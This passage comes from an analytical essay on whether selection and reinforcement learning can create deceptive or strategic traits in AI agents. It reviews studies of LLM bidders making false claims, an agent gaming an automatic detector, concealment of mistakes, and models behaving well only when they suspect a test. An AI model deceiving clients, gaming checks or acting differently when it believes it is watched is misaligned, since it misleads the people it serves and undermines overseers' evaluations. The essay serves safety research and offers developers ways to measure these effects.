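The result also depends on which designs count as reachable. A deceptive design is reachable if some chain of working programs leads to it with a probability above zero. Because the model treats the population as infinitely divisible, even one chance in 10³⁰ is enough. In a real population of 1,000 agents, such a design would almost certainly never appear. If no reachable program is more deceptive than the first one, the theorem still holds, but selection can't increase deception beyond that program's level.

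Harris's theorem is much better evidence about the direction of selection than about its speed, because it describes what happens in the limit, which could take ten generations or ten billion to approach. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of their code, either of which could make useful combinations appear sooner.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but Harris accepts that AI systems might still game the tests. For example, the agent that removed the markers got its perfect score from an automatic detector, without persuading anyone.

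### When biological generation counts carry over

The formula for how fast a trait spreads applies to AI systems as well as to bacteria. If half of a company's agents already hide their mistakes, how fast the habit spreads over the next few rounds of selection doesn't depend on whether it came from a random error or from human text.

Generation counts for building a new trait apply to AI systems only under much stricter conditions. New variants would have to be about as random as in the biological case, with changes about as small, a similar number of births per generation, and similar rewards for the intermediate steps. None of the four levels in the table comes close to meeting the first condition, because developers, gradients or language models direct the changes. An agent that copied itself across the internet with occasional random errors would be a better match, but if it could also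 edit its own code, it might soon stop depending on those errors for new variants.

Boudry is therefore right that AI systems haven't been through thousands of generations of blind selection, which would take centuries at the pace of public releases. Strategic traits could still appear sooner, because the four levels have other ways of producing them. A language model that can already hide a file could include that ability in the first agent it designs. If it can't, it may have to discover the steps one at a time, and the Avida evidence about unrewarded steps would again be relevant.

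For directed variation, it is more useful to know how often a system proposes a trait than how many generations a microbe needed to evolve a different one. Developers can measure this rate. If a model writes 3,000 new agents under realistic conditions and none conceals anything, the true rate of concealment is probably below one in 1,000, provided that the developers would have recognised it. They would need to repeat the measurement after each change to the model, since a model that is better at designing agents may propose traits that its predecessor never did.

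## What selection and training have so far changed in language models

Language models already deceive people in some settings, so researchers can measure how competition or further training changes an existing strategic trait. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents built on six models bid for contracts. The agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-turn sessions, even when their instructions did not mention deception.

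### One round of revised instructions

Each of the 50 bidding scenarios has a client with a job to offer and two agents that compete for it. Each agent has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and timelines. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the client and receives only what the bidders write. In a separate role as auditor, GPT-4o compares the bids with the private profiles and counts the false claims.

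After a session, an agent reads the transcript and the result, draws a lesson and rewrites its own instructions. The researchers allowed only one such revision. When the instructions permitted deception, it raised the win rate of Qwen3-Max-Preview, a Chinese model, from 12% to 56%. All six models also won more often when the instructions said nothing about deception:

| Average of the six models | Before revision | After revision |
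|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Deception was already so common that revision could hardly spread it further. The main change was that the agents won more than six times as often, which looks like the refinement of an existing trait. Ying and colleagues write that Qwen made more false claims when deception was allowed, but their figures show a slight fall, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session. The density of deception in its text, measured separately, did rise, from 0.70 to 0.82.

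It isn't clear that better lies won the contracts, because an agent that has read the transcript of a lost bid also knows what its rival offered and what the client seemed to want. When Ying and colleagues steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini's win rate reached 100%, although the Gemini and Kimi versions steered this way still averaged more than five false claims per session. They argue that deceptive strategies carry over better to new situations. When they tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, Qwen won 100% of the time after deception-guided revision and 67% after honesty-guided revision, a difference of three scenarios.

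They also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from game theory for a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Testing this would have required a population made up mostly of deceivers, with a few honest agents whose numbers could grow or shrink. In their experiment, each agent had exactly one successor, a revised version of itself. The agents changed by learning from experience, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the whole change belongs to the transmission term.

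Selection could then spread the winning instructions if users copied them. If the number of copies were proportional to wins, instructions that win 56% of bids would grow from 1% to 99% of a population in about six generations, replacing instructions that win 12%. In practice, the advantage of the better instructions would probably shrink as more competing bidders used them.

### Cooperation passed between generations

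Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, discarded unsuccessful agents. In each generation, 12 agents played 12 rounds of a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. The whole group gets richer if everyone gives generously, but each agent gains by keeping what it has. The richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment was run five times with each of three models, for ten generations each time.

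Cooperation increased substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it declined slightly in every run with GPT-4o. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. The agents could therefore already cooperate at the start, and small initial differences may have determined whether cooperation lasted.

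Selection was probably only part of the cause of the changes in cooperation. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude's own tendencies made strategies more generous with each generation and GPT-4o's made them less generous, cooperation could have risen with Claude and fallen with GPT-4o even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't rule this out. They had also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection.

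### Selection with a control group

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The model that rewrote the prompts was given no information about the market.

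In one market, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, it lost nothing for wrong answers but paid one unit for each token of output. In the control runs, the researchers removed two agents at random every round and also chose parents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Replacements per round |
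|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 |

In the market with fines, each run had only about 18 or 19 replacements, fewer than the number of agents in the population. Selection could work this quickly because the model could already do the sums when it wrote out its working, so the prompts only had to make it write the working out. In the market with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. Their prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

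Accuracy also seemed to rise in the control runs, although with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. Rewriting alone may favour prompts that encourage longer working. If that effect is proportional to the number of replacements, it would account for only about 11 of the 57 percentage points gained in the market with fines.

No one paid for wrong answers in the token market, but accuracy still collapsed because it depends on writing out the steps, which cost money. Something similar happened in the Illinois maize, where starch fell as oil and protein rose. The domestication argument assumes that the traits people want don't come bundled with traits they don't want, and in the token market a single price was enough to make that assumption fail. But giving short, wrong answers isn't a strategic trait, and these agents couldn't have schemed to survive, since they had no memory and no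 information that they could go bankrupt.

Selection can also run for much longer without producing anything new. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users for 2,000 generations, which is within the range of Boudry's "thousands". Each user had one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. The users then tended to copy whoever earned more in games about sharing resources. When 64 agents played together, 81% to 91% of users ended up giving selfish instructions, and the groups achieved between 4% and 23% of the possible gains. In groups of four, cooperation did much better in two of the three games.

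But the models had written every strategy before the simulation began. Mutation could switch a user to another model or attitude, but it couldn't create a new strategy, however many generations the simulation ran. The 2,000 generations show which existing strategies win under these rules, and Willis and colleagues don't offer them as an estimate of how long this would take among real users.

Language models' behavior can change with their circumstances, without any selection. In the simulations of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive under moderate pressure. Agents never attacked when they all survived and competed for mates instead. The paper attributes both patterns to what the language model learned in pre-training, which it compares to "genetic memory".

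### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Companies change their models mainly by training them. In the kind of reinforcement learning used for mathematics and programming, a model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. If it only makes them use existing abilities more often, it can make an existing form of deception common but can't create a new one.

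They often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds in a share p of attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of them trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version did with 128 attempts each. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's working on 25 hard problems it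 had answered correctly, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

Problems that require using tools over many steps might have been different, because ordinary text contains fewer examples of them. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested 14 pairs of models on three sets of such tasks. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the trained model gained less from repeated attempts than its base model did. Their results for a Google model, Gemma-4-31B, on simulated online shopping show how this happens:

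| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% of tasks | 26% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

Training made some successes reliable and eliminated others. Selection in a population can likewise remove rare variants that would have been useful later. The changes in the models may not be due to reinforcement learning alone, since companies also train them on examples and don't fully disclose their methods.

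Common training methods fail to produce new abilities because they compare each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt in a group fails, they all score the same, and training has nothing to favour. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by having a teacher supply worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve. They then continued with reinforcement learning and repeated the process three times. The share of problems that the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied directed variation, and training then made the new approach reliable.

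### Longer training and partial credit

Short experiments may underestimate what reinforcement learning can add. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) followed a model through a longer run. The number of problems the model could solve with many attempts fell sharply until about step 160, then rose slowly along with its success on first attempts.

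*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of a new ability. Each puzzle involves writing a program, in a language the researchers invented, for a factory that sorts robots by patterns of coloured tape. A small model never produced a fully correct program in 128 attempts at each puzzle. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress.

The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Training on partial credit alone also stalled, and full solutions remained extremely rare. But when they used partial credit for a while and then returned to rewarding only full solutions, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. At 768 attempts per step, the flat period included about 346,000 attempts.

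In Avida, too, populations evolved EQU only when simpler functions earned rewards, and it appeared suddenly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that this pattern can arise in a simplified model of training. If training mixes easy and hard tasks and the gap in difficulty is large, reward on the hard tasks stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly. Meanwhile, practice on the easy tasks keeps improving features that the hard ones need.

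The small model might have solved a puzzle eventually. If the researchers tested all 100 of their held-out puzzles, zero successes in 12,800 attempts would show only that its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. This hardly matters for estimating how long training takes, because an ability that appears less than once in several thousand attempts is new for most practical purposes, and partial credit allowed training to produce it.

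### Combining skills

Agents may have the parts of a deceptive strategy long before they put them together, so for strategic traits it matters whether training on separate skills is enough to combine them. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in made-up systems of algebra, then tested them on problems needing two to five operations. They argue that better single steps can make a previously unsolvable problem solvable. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes five steps in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts. At 70% per step, it completes them in about 17%.

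Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability. By their definition, a model lacks an ability if it succeeds in less than about 2.3% of attempts. But a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. So part of the dispute is about how many attempts a model should get before concluding that it lacks an ability.

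In other experiments, having the separate skills was not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after training but still failed on most problems that needed both. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that after a model had studied examples of two linked sub-problems, reinforcement learning could teach it to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the sub-problems separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which models learned to combine skills they already had.

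Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. In Wang's algebra problems, a model repeats one kind of operation and passes on the result, while many of the problems in *OMEGA* require it to work out how two different methods fit together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more dependably than training on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks. So a model that plans well and predicts its supervisor's beliefs well may still not combine the two skills to conceal anything. Rewarding it for long tasks that need both could teach it to combine them, even if the developers didn't intend it.

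### How rare a behaviour can be

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning picks up a rare behaviour. They first trained small language models only on simple puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so it is better to switch to the hammer after the key has failed twice. By changing the games used in this first stage, the researchers controlled how often the models already switched in time when reinforcement learning began.

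When switching was rare, the model usually learned to switch either in all nine kinds of puzzle or in none. Of 210 training runs, 138 ended with switching in none, 53 in all nine, and 19 in between. The result depended mainly on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the model switched and won in at least one attempt. With about 10 such groups expected, the model learned to switch in one run in ten. With 35, it learned to in half the runs, and with 80, in nine out of ten.

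The number of training steps mattered much less. Six of 10 runs learned to switch whether the same 1,600 problems were spread over the original number of steps or four times as many. But when the researchers showed the models 400 problems eight times each instead of once, the number of successful runs rose from 1 in 10 to all 10, because each repeat gave the models another chance to succeed. With an even rarer form of switching, none of 90 runs succeeded on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times that budget.

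These figures allow a rough estimate for other behaviours. If a model successfully conceals a mistake in one of every 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of including a success. It would take about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts, to reach 35 successful groups. This threshold varies with the training method and the size of the model, so it could be quite different for a large commercial model.

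When a model did learn to switch, it also became more likely to switch in cases it had not learned from. In one run, the model never tried the hammer in one kind of puzzle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training may therefore not have to instill a general disposition separately in every setting, whereas evolution might have to if it built the disposition from narrow responses. However, the nine kinds of puzzle had the same structure, and situations that call for deception vary much more.

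### Differences between models

Commercial models differ more in some behaviours than in others. In the bidding experiment, all six models made false claims in most sessions. Cooperation varied more in one of the games that Willis and colleagues used. Strategies that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the common good cooperated 68% of the time on average, compared with 67% for those from GPT-5.4 Mini and 39% for those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

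If models differ enough, customers can change how common a behaviour is in a single round of choices. If one model cheats on 1% of its tasks and an equally popular one cheats on 63%, about 32% of all tasks involve cheating. If nine in ten customers then choose the more honest model, that share falls to 7%, and if nine in ten choose the other, it rises to about 57%. Neither change requires any model to acquire a new trait. The customers' choice depends on whether they notice the cheating and whether it makes a model look more useful.

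Developers can also change the trait themselves. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 40% of test scenarios and its retrained successor breaks it in 4%.

The odds of breaking the rule have then fallen by a factor of 16. Selection that gave better-behaved variants a 10% advantage would need about 29 generations to produce the same reduction, whereas retraining could produce it between one release and the next.

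### When models suspect a test

The change in behaviour may be smaller than such scores suggest, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test.

In the example, suppose the successor suspects a test in 90% of the scenarios and never breaks the rule in those. If it breaks the rule in 40% of the rest, as its predecessor did overall, its overall rate is 0.1 × 40%, or 4%. Suspicion could therefore produce the whole improvement without any change in how the model behaves when it thinks its actions have real effects. This is an extreme case, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, but the score alone can't rule it out.

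The same doubt applies to comparisons between companies, since the model with the best score may just be the best at recognising tests. More retraining doesn't necessarily help, because developers may reward good behaviour only in tests that the model recognises. Under the behavioral selection model, a pattern that makes the model always respect limits would then earn the same reward as one that makes it respect them only during tests.

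Developers could check whether a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test by running the same scenario with and without the clues that suggest one. If the model breaks the rule much more often without the clues, its good score came at least partly from suspicion. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the model might have suspected a test both times.
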